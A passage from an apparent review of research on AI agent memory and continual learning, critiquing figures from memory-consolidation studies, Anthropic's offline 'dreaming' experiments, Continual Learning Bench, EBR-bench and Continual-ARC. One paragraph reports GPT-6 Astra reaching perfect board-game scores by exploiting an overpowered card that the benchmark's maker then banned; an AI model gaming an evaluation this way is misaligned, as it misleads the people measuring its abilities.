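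### Which part of an update does the harm

Zhang and colleagues also tested limiting how much of the memory an update can change. GPT-5.4 worked through 400 puzzles with known solutions, updating its memory after each one, and then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without memory, its accuracy was 38.6%.

| What an update can do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2 |
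| Add entries only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0 |
| Add entries without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6 |

Every restriction on rewriting raised accuracy. The table doesn't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that rewriting entries in place is the most damaging single step. Going from rewriting to adding closed only 6.8 points of the 33.4-point gap, and this gain could be chance because the score for rewriting varied by about seven points between runs. Hiding the old entries added another 20 points, and allowing deletion instead added 14.

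The largest problem in this test was therefore probably that old entries influenced new ones. A model that reads a wrong rule while writing the next entry may repeat it, much as Wang and colleagues suspect in their work on error reproduction. If the model can delete the rule, it can keep the error out of later entries.

Hiding the old entries isn't practical, because the model can't avoid duplicating entries it can't see. With eight puzzles per update, the model wrote almost five times as many entries when the old ones were hidden as when they were visible, and the memory outgrew the context window before the end. Hiding them also no longer improved the score, which was 56% after 200 puzzles, compared with 58% when they were visible. With fewer updates, old mistakes have fewer chances to spread, and seeing the existing entries may help the model decide where new information belongs.

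Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes an entry. The gap may instead come from the format, since the solved puzzles included working code and the entries were prose. When the researchers kept the solved puzzles but gave the solutions in prose, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with entries that the model wrote once and never revised.

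Updating less often also helped. Final accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite its memory after every puzzle and 59.0% when it could do so only after every 32 puzzles, though 59.0% was still well below 76.6%. A larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles belong together, and the text goes through fewer rewrites.

Another option is to let the model decide whether to consolidate. In one version, GPT-5.4 could keep solved puzzles, delete them or turn them into general entries. It filled most of the space with solved puzzles and wrote few general entries. Nearly all the benefit came from the solved puzzles. With only the general entries, accuracy never rose above the level without memory. In this test, the model did as well or better when it could only keep or delete solved puzzles.

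### Checking the headline figure

Zhang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often GPT-5.4 fails, after consolidation, on puzzles it had already solved. The failure rate is 54% in the abstract and 46% in the introduction, and the results section reports that accuracy fell to 54%. An appendix gives the count as 10 solved out of 19, or 52.6%. The abstract therefore seems to report the success rate as a failure rate.

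The starting score of 100% is also misleading. The researchers chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them without memory, but a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles. It will solve about 70 of them, and if it tries those 70 again under the same conditions, it will solve about 49. Its accuracy on the chosen puzzles seems to fall from 100% to 70%, although the model has not changed.

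Over ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 55.8% when the model updated its memory after each puzzle and 70.0% when it wrote the memory from all the puzzles together. The second method solved 18 of the 19 in the original run, so that result was partly luck. Both averages come from the same chosen puzzles, so the selection can't easily explain the 14-point difference. The researchers don't report a score from repeated runs without memory for these 19.

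They do report one for the larger set of all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

The repeated runs largely rule out chance as the cause of the drop, because accuracy fell by 20 points, about four times the typical variation between runs. They also replace the artificial 100% with a realistic baseline of 58.5%, though this may still be slightly too high because the same runs seem to have been used both to choose the puzzles and to measure the baseline. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% avoids this problem, since neither figure was used to choose the puzzles. On average, accuracy fell only a little after one round but a lot after ten.

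The last column looks biased too, because every puzzle in the set had to be one that the model could solve without memory. But selection can't explain much of the change. A puzzle that the model solves half the time has only about a one in 1,000 chance of ten failures in a row, yet after ten rounds 13 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in every run. The other 20 must have had an average success rate of

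0.385 × 33 / 20 ≈ 0.64.

Consolidation therefore made some puzzles almost impossible and left the rest about as easy as before, as one would expect if the memory had lost or misdescribed whole types of puzzle. The regression is real, but 20 points is a better estimate of its size than the original experiment's 46.

Automatically improving the prompt for a damaged memory recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best-performing prompt included an instruction to treat the stored strategy as "only a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using the memory less.

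### Stronger models and other systems

A capable agent might avoid these mistakes if it had full control of its memory. Zhang and colleagues ran four recent models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let them inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
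|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, ending at 48% compared with 40% without memory, so the caption is wrong that every model falls to or below its level without memory. Of the other three models, two ended lower than they began and one returned to its starting level. Sonnet's remaining lead was only four puzzles, so the safest reading is that memory still helped it somewhat or made no difference.

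Comparing the best result with the last one also exaggerates the decline. Suppose a model's true accuracy never changes and the researchers measure it seven times, with random errors with a standard deviation of five points. On average, the highest measurement will exceed the last by almost seven points. Chance could therefore explain much of a 10-point drop, but probably not the 22-point drops of GLM and DeepSeek.

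The same caution applies to a broader test of seven memory systems. Each declined from its peak in at least one setting, but almost any noisy series of results would do the same. On AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, ACE fell by 50 points and Dynamic Cheatsheet by 20, too much to dismiss as noise. With Claude Sonnet 5, they fell by 10 and 14 points, respectively. Some other declines were smaller than one point.

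Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers added unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens, accuracy was less than four points lower than with about 99,000 tokens.

### Offline review

A system can review many runs together while the agent is idle, instead of updating its memory during every run. Anthropic has a feature that rebuilds a memory store from past sessions in this way, a process the company calls dreaming. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a dreaming job cleans up duplicates and outdated entries and writes a new store, leaving the original intact. If the new store is worse, the developer can go back to the old one.

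Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) covers several experiments with the method. Park (2026) explains in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that the company distinguishes four layers of stored information. The lowest is the transcripts, which are complete records of what the agent saw and did. Above them are notes the agent chose to write, then linked pages on particular subjects, and finally a short text that the system loads at the start of every session. Dreaming can correct the notes, build the pages and select what goes into the short text. The transcripts provide the evidence for checking all of this.

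机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes in detail an experiment with the game *Pokémon Red*, in which Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. There is a ledge near the western entrance that a player can jump down but not climb back up, and Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark. It once wrongly noted that this building was on the eastern side. It then recorded that it had finished with Mt. Moon, walked off in the wrong direction and fell down the ledge. It took the fall as a sign that it had gone too far west, so it didn't question the note.

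Anthropic ran a dreaming job on the folder that contained this error. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the other side. With the uncorrected note, it fell down the ledge three times, tried to stop playing, retreated to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean City.

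The case shows that a transcript can settle a question that the notes alone can't. A model with only the false note would have had no reason to doubt it and could have copied it into every later version. But this is one error in one game, and it was easy to check because the transcript recorded the building's location. A transcript is less helpful when the mistake is an inference, such as why a run failed. It also can't show that a form has changed since the last session.

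A larger experiment tested whether repeated offline work improves a memory or degrades it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 agents about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, the agents wrote linked pages about the files, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Claude then answered 25 questions using only these pages. Its answers met 13% of the grading criteria with the pages from after 2 sessions and 48% with those from after 128.

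This is the opposite of the decline that Zhang and colleagues found. Access to the original files may explain the difference, because an agent that can reopen a file can restore a detail that an earlier version left out. However, the agents were also still discovering new material in a very large collection, so the pages had a lot of room to improve. The pages also summarised documents rather than the agent's own past attempts at tasks.

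The pages worked best as an addition to the originals. Searching the files directly met 53% of the criteria, more than the pages alone, and combining the two met 61%. The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, though building the pages beforehand took a lot of computation. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with the pages and 73% with search alone. In another test, where most answers were each contained in a single document, the pages brought no clear benefit. In a third test, Claude turned ten documents into 68 pages that took up 1.77 times as much space as the originals.

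Offline work can also lose information. In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time, overwriting one another's work and leaving out some terms. A legal briefing based on the table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failure and revised its own instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage improved. Merging less and keeping more of the original wording also worked best in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

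### Offline review or an update after every run

Unlike an update after every run, dreaming lets the model review many sessions together, so it has a better chance of noticing which ones are related. It can also check old notes against transcripts instead of relying on its own earlier wording. The notes are rewritten less often, and the previous version is kept. But if the review runs at night, an agent may repeat a mistake all day even though the morning's run showed how to avoid it.

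An agent can also combine the two methods by writing quick notes during a task and reorganising them later. This avoids a problem that Anthropic saw in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had filled its Pokémon memory with 413 files. At one stage, it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), similarly, one part of the system writes down information quickly after each session, and a model trained for the purpose consolidates it offline.

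No published experiment seems to compare dreaming directly with updates after every run. The Pokémon test compared a memory corrected by dreaming with the same memory left uncorrected. The document tests compared the pages with search, or with fewer sessions of the same process. Park also warns that Anthropic's experiments used different models, data and scoring, so their results can't be used to rank memory methods. The results also don't show that frequent updates always fail, since Claude models in another of Anthropic's tests benefited from notes they revised after each question.

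In the nearest controlled comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, the same model wrote a memory either from all 19 puzzles together or after each puzzle in turn. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with the first method and 55.8% with the second. In their original run, the first method's accuracy stayed high even after 50 rounds of rewriting, which suggests that repetition does less harm when the model sees all the evidence each time. But every solution in that experiment was correct, so it didn't test whether rewriting can find a false note, which was the main purpose of dreaming in the Pokémon case.

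A fair test would give both methods the same runs, model and amount of computation, and include some wrong notes for them to find. It would also need a third agent that kept the runs and never merged them, because that simple method did better than either kind of consolidation in most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

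## Whether agents improve over a sequence of tasks

If an agent's experience memory works, the agent should do better on later tasks because of what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this ability continual learning. It is hard to measure because an agent's scores can rise without any learning or stay flat despite a lot of it.

### Rising scores and the reset control

Suppose the booking agent completes 50% of its tasks in January and 80% in June. Its memory may be the reason, but the June requests may also have been simpler. Or the firm may have moved some bookings to a well-known website covered in the model's training data. In that case, an agent with an empty memory would have done just as well.

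Retries can create the same impression. An agent that has a 30% chance of completing a task and makes five independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

even if it remembers nothing from one attempt to the next. If researchers count a task as complete after any success, their curve will climb from 30% to 83%.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with differences in difficulty and prior knowledge by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run, the system keeps whatever it has learned. In the other, the reset control, it starts every task afresh. The gain on task t is the difference between the two scores:

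gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(reset)

A task that is easy for the model is easy in both runs, so its easiness doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The table shows two invented sequences of four bookings, scored from 0 to 100.

| Sequence | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks get easier, with memory | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 62.5 |
| Tasks get easier, reset | 40 | 50 | 65 | 85 | 60.0 |
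| Tasks get harder, with memory | 40 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 42.5 |
| Tasks get harder, reset | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25.0 |

In the first sequence, the score with memory more than doubles, but the average gain from memory is only 2.5 points. In the second, the average gain is 17.5 points, even though the score with memory ends where it began.

To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

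normalised gain = (average with memory − average with reset) / (maximum − average with reset)

The two sequences have normalised gains of 2.5 / 40 ≈ 6% and 17.5 / 75 ≈ 23%.

A system that does badly with an empty memory has more to gain, so it can show a high gain and still perform poorly, which is why the absolute score matters too. Gain also includes everything the agent carries over, whether a better method, a fact or an example of the expected answer format. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) advises companies to make the same comparison with a wiped agent when familiar work returns, and to track cost and how often a person has to step in, as well as accuracy.

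### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark has six sequences of problems. Each has a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but couldn't know from training. Two or three specialists in the field reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that experience should help. The number of problems in each sequence is in brackets.

- Database queries (40): the agent answers questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars.
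- Spectrum monitoring (90): the agent reads radio scans and reports which frequencies are in use, including those of transmitters that are silent at the moment.
- Sales forecasting (12): the agent predicts furniture sales for stores with their own growth patterns.
- Software engineering (19): the agent resolves issues in one shared codebase and scores more for using fewer steps.
- Disease studies (20): the agent estimates patients' survival from clinical studies that define their variables in different ways.
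- Poker (120): the agent plays against an opponent whose fixed strategy has weaknesses.

On the database task, the agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction it leaves unused. An agent that makes 3 queries, for example, scores 0.8. Halfway through the task, the table names and column formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

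Spectrum monitoring rewards a simpler kind of memory. The score is the overlap between the reported and true frequencies, divided by the range they cover together. If transmitters occupy 40 MHz but only half of that range is active during a scan, an agent that reports only the active half scores 0.5. The reset agent cannot know about the silent transmitters, however capable its model is. A high gain on this task therefore shows that a system can keep a list of facts, which is less than learning to do a job better.

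The simplest system in the comparison keeps the full history of earlier problems and feedback in the context window. In the notepad system, the model maintains its own notes, and the software adds them to the prompt at every step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a list of separate entries and edits it after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex continue one long conversation and summarise it when it gets too long.

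The table groups the results by model. The score is the average on a scale where 0 is GPT-5.4's result with no earlier experience and 100 is the maximum. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| Model | System | Score (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
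| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 10.2 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
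| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 8.0 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −5.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, no memory system clearly beat keeping the plain history, and some did much worse, including ACE, the most expensive of all. The researchers conclude that the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the highest scores, but the comparisons within each model are closer. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the plain history had practically the same gain at the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the plain history.

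With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad agent made a respectable gain of 18.2% but scored far below the same model with its full history, so one measure isn't enough. The notepad agent must have started from a lower level, perhaps because keeping notes distracted the model from the problem.

Short sequences also favour the plain history. The longest has 120 problems, and a history of that length may still fit into a modern context window. A year of office work would not, so the agent would have to select or shorten its records. Keeping everything gave the worst results in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, but it may also have done so well here because the history includes feedback. An agent that can see an earlier answer was wrong has less reason to copy it.

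Agents improved more on some tasks than on others. With the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, sales forecasting scores rose by the third problem and stayed up, and spectrum monitoring scores climbed steadily. On the database task, the agent with its history did better mainly because the reset agent often scored zero. There was hardly any gain on software engineering, poker or the disease studies. In the disease studies, every system seems to have followed chance correlations, although the specialists had judged the real pattern learnable. The best overall result captured only a quarter of the available improvement.

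Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, still listed the same twelve systems on its *Continual Learning Bench* web page in late November 2026, with no model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Some of the page's figures differ from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, the notepad's gain is 15.6%, double the paper's figure, and Mem0's is 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for the full history. The full history still has the two highest scores, but these figures make its advantage over Mem0 even less certain.

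The page also breaks down the results for a single task, apparently spectrum monitoring. Every system had a total reset score of about 19.8 on this task. With experience, GPT-5.4 reached 46.2 using the full history and 33.8 using Mem0, but stayed at 19.8 using ACE. ACE may have saved general strategies when the task called for a list of frequencies.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

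An average gain can combine the effects of two abilities, plasticity and stability. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) defines plasticity as how much learning a task improves the agent's performance on it, and stability as how that learning affects its performance on earlier tasks. For example, if learning to handle expense claims raises the booking agent's score on claims from 40 to 70 but lowers its score on bookings from 80 to 75, its plasticity is 30 points and its stability is −5 points.

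The conflict between the two is an old problem in training, where changing the weights for a new task can erase what the network needed for an old one. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, agents that learn through stored text face a similar trade-off. New entries can interfere with old ones even if none of the old ones are deleted. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a coding agent might learn a repair rule from errors at the boundaries of a range, store it in a shared memory, and later find it in the prompt for an unrelated sorting error.

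Asawa and colleagues split their gains slightly differently. They define stability as the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has only its old knowledge, and plasticity as the gain on the problems that follow, when it also has feedback from the new conditions. Their stability measures how well old knowledge carries over, but it doesn't test whether the agent could still do the earlier problems.

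Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less to new information. Agents adapted faster with the full history and with Claude Code. With ACE, and with GPT-5.4 using its full history, stability was close to zero, so nearly all the gain came from repeated work under the same conditions. A short set of notes may preserve what several conditions have in common, while a full history gives the latest examples in detail. On the database task, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

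The result also depends on how the tasks in a sequence are related. An agent can score well by copying if it handles a hundred almost identical bookings, while memory can only be useless or harmful if the tasks have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) criticises recent benchmarks for running "naive task streams" with little analysis of these relationships. It argues that an agent that learns continually should build up reusable experience, improve over time and avoid interference from experience that doesn't apply. A single average over a mixed sequence can't show whether an agent meets each of these requirements, since gains on similar tasks may cancel out harm on the others.

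*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in ladders of five levels. The levels are linked by design, through shared tools and skills, data, strategies, knowledge of the user or knowledge of the field. Researchers can then test which kinds of connection a memory system uses.

### Replaying a board game

Another way to control the tasks is to repeat the same one. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, chose the game because it is complex but obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned good strategies in training. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and offers up to 21 objectives. The agent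 has the rulebook and can write notes for later playthroughs. The agent is told that only the last few playthroughs will count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

When the benchmark came out in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier only because their first attempts were better, so their higher final scores were not evidence of better learning.

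The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Experts lose about 0.6 cards per round to damage, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so their days lasted about half as many rounds as an expert's. They also experimented little with the choice of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice as many objectives as the weakest. Some agents used the same one of the 32 basic deck types in every practice game.

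To test whether the agents' notes were the problem, the researchers gave the agents a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. The agents then completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so better notes would have helped, but the agents also had trouble acting on good advice. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later had a larger effect.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a control that Epoch added to the benchmark in late July. An agent normally plays eight practice games followed by two that count, and its result is the better of those two. In the control, it plays only two games and tries to score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is the difference between the normal and control results. Both conditions use the better of two games, so retries don't inflate the comparison. The agent can still use notes from its first control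 game in the second, so the learning score may be slightly too low.

In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. The claim that AI doesn't get better at this game with practice is now out of date. But Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them because the extra games made little difference.

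The highest scores are harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had found the same method, but Epoch banned the card because it bypassed much of the strategy the game was supposed to test. Only the comparison with the two-game control can show whether a model found the trick through practice or worked it out from the rules.

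The software around the model also affects these results. It summarises the conversation once it reaches a set length. Changing that length moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and Claude Fable 5's by 12 points in the opposite direction. These effects are about as large as most models' gains from eight games of practice.

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, thought that the set-up held the agents back. It found uncorrected contradictions in the agents' notes, and irrelevant anecdotes where long-term strategies should have been. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes at regular intervals, but Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted. The learning scores are therefore for models with a very basic memory, and a better design might raise them.

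### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

Anthropic published experiments in November 2026 that compare how successive Claude models use memory. One used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. As 机器之心 describes it, Claude answered each question in a new session and was then told the correct answer. It could carry forward only a folder of notes. To benefit from a mistake, it had to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and write a rule for later questions.

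Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing and left scattered files of untested ideas. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and corrected the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process, and most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, earlier answers and warnings.

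Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed the process. They scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory and slightly better without it, so their gain from memory must have been slightly smaller. On this task, the benefit of memory seems to have stopped growing after Opus 5, even though the models kept improving.

Instructions had opposite effects on older and newer models. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without being told to. Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when Anthropic added a line telling it to read the notes first and test its guesses. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved markedly when told only that the notes folder existed. Telling them to record only failures removed most of that gain.

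The effect of this rule differs from the results of Lee and colleagues, who found lessons from failures alone more useful than lessons from successes alone in two of their test environments. The kind of task may explain the difference. A successful database query shows which table holds the answer and what its values look like, and an agent that records only failures loses that information. A chore in a simulated household depends less on such details, so a lesson from a failure may be more useful there.

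Anthropic also compared the notes that two models had made after about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*, a game in which badges measure progress. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, had earned one badge and had 413 files in 225 folders. It had created a separate file for every battle, item and character it met, and many of these files became outdated. The newer model, Fable 5, had earned four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus an overview file at the top. Lorica's count of ten files includes the overview.

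Fable 5 mostly left out of its notes what the screen already displayed, such as its position and money, and saved plans, routes and rules it had tested. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it noted that changing the rhythm of its button presses had worked immediately, and that it should try this after three failures in a row. Opus 5.5 used a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

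These runs show that newer models write more selective notes, but they don't show how much the notes contributed to the results. Fable 5 is also a much better player than Sonnet 3.7, and neither model had a reset control, so Fable 5 might have earned more badges even with an empty folder.

Anthropic tested its own models in its own product, Claude Managed Agents, and sells the memory features that the results support, so it had good reason to look for settings in which memory works. That incentive is less likely to explain the finding about failure-only notes, because in that case Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory after a plausible instruction.

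### Better memory designs or better models

Memory design may be what limits how much agents improve. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4's gain ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the memory system. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had an agent search for better designs by writing them as programs, including what to store and how to update and retrieve it. The designs it found led to better and more efficient learning than the best human-made ones in all four domains tested.

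Software design still matters with very capable models, which can perform much worse when the software discards their earlier work. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of grid games without instructions, using software that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. With the benchmark's default software, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000 instead of $19,000. The result bears only indirectly on experience memories, because the software preserved information within a game, not from one task to another.

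The other reading is that older models couldn't make good use of a memory, whatever its design. The best evidence for this comes from EBR-bench, whose agents had a folder for notes from the start. Learning scores rose from about zero in July to between two and five objectives in October as newer models arrived. Epoch reports that the more capable models also took better notes. But it changed the instructions and other settings during those months, so the newer models may not account for the whole increase. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's notes as unusually precise and dense. The model invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans.

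Sonnet 4.6 is the most informative case because it appears in two of the experiments. With its full history in the prompt, it had the highest gain in Continual Learning Bench. In Anthropic's test, it had to open its own notes and often didn't. It could evidently learn from experience that the software supplied, but it was weak at retrieving and maintaining that experience itself. A design that adds past runs to the prompt automatically should help such a model a great deal. A newer model that reads and tests its notes unprompted needs less of this help, and a rigid rule about what to store can make it perform worse.

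Capability alone doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 full control of its notes, it solved fewer puzzles after 400 updates than it had with no memory. In Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than Sonnet 4.6 did and cost more to run, even though Opus 4.7 is the stronger model in most respects.

Experience memory may help little on some kinds of work, whatever the model or memory design. A developer whose company had built a product around saved agent sessions reports that letting agents search those sessions did not help on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context (theahura, 2026, in *Agentics*). The post gives no figures, but the result fits the software task in Continual Learning Bench, where even the best system gained almost nothing. An agent with an empty memory can still read the code,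 which already contains much of what it would have learned from earlier sessions.

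## Recurring tasks, new tasks and the comparison with training

Specialisation means doing familiar kinds of task better or more efficiently. A booking agent that has used the same form for months may finish a booking in a third of the steps and still be no better than a new agent at filing an expense claim. Getting better at unfamiliar kinds of task is harder, because the agent has to learn something that also applies outside the work it has done.

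Tasks vary in how familiar they are to an agent. The most familiar case is a retry of the same task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights several attempts at 97 tasks. On the first attempt, when the memories were still empty, the agents solved between 5 and 9 tasks with or without a memory. On later attempts, the agents with memories improved. A request for another room in Leeds is slightly less familiar than a retry, an expense claim in the same office software is less familiar than that, and a task in entirely different software is the least familiar of the four. A gain on one of these kinds of task doesn't imply a gain on the next, less familiar kind.

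### How Continual-ARC works

In Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL, problems appear once or return unchanged, so neither benchmark can show whether an agent retains skills it can apply to new versions of old problems. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. Its main version uses 25 types of coloured-grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, each with its own hidden rule. A program generates new puzzles of each type, so the agent can reuse the rule for that type but never an old answer.

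The agent works through 200 puzzles, eight of each type. About four types are in use at any time, and a type usually appears a few times before a longer break. Half of all repeats come within five puzzles of the type's previous appearance, but the longest gap is 141 puzzles. New types keep appearing until round 97. Every puzzle is labelled with its type, so the agent doesn't have to recognise familiar puzzles itself, as it would in ordinary work.

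At first, the agent sees only the grid it has to transform. It can request up to eight worked examples, called demonstrations, and each one uses one point of its budget. A wrong answer also uses one point, and the agent learns only that it was wrong. After eight wrong answers, the puzzle ends and counts as using the whole budget of 16 points. An agent that succeeds after three demonstrations and one wrong answer uses 4 points, or 25% of the budget. An agent that remembers the rule can answer immediately and use no points.

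After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests. The first has 100 new puzzles of the 25 familiar types and measures specialisation. The second has 100 puzzles with rules the agent has never seen. Nothing the agent learns from one test puzzle carries over to another.

### The share learned

Let U be the average percentage of the budget that an agent uses over the 200 puzzles, and U₀ the percentage used by its reset control. U* is the cost with perfect memory, where the agent pays the reset agent's price for the first puzzle of each type and nothing for the other seven. The share learned is

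L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*).

Suppose an agent uses 60% of the budget with resets, would use 10% with perfect memory, and actually uses 45%. Then L = (60 − 45) / (60 − 10) = 0.3, so its memory achieved 30% of the possible reduction. An agent that keeps nothing scores 0, and one whose memory makes it worse scores below 0.

On the two tests, the best possible cost is zero, so the formula is simpler:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

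For example, one agent used 4.6% of the budget on familiar types, compared with 17.7% for its reset control, which gives S = (17.7 − 4.6) / 17.7 = 0.74.

The reset control matters because even models with no memory used 3 to 16 percentage points more of the budget on returning puzzles than on the first puzzle of each type.

### What agents saved

The simplest baseline with a memory is a cache that keeps every demonstration the model buys and shows it again for free whenever the same type of task returns. It doesn't store any rules or lessons. An agent whose notes save less than this cache would have done better to copy down the examples.

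The program library is a stronger baseline in which the model writes its rule as a Python program. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the software stores it and runs it first whenever that type of task appears again.

Lenton and colleagues compared both baselines with prime-agent, a general-purpose agent program that lets the model keep its own notes. In one version, they told the model to write a program for each puzzle type, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. They also trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The table gives the results with 95% intervals in brackets.

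| Model and method | Share learned (L) | Saved on familiar types (S) | Saved on new types (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, own notes | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| GLM, demonstration cache | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| GLM, told to store programs | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.75) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
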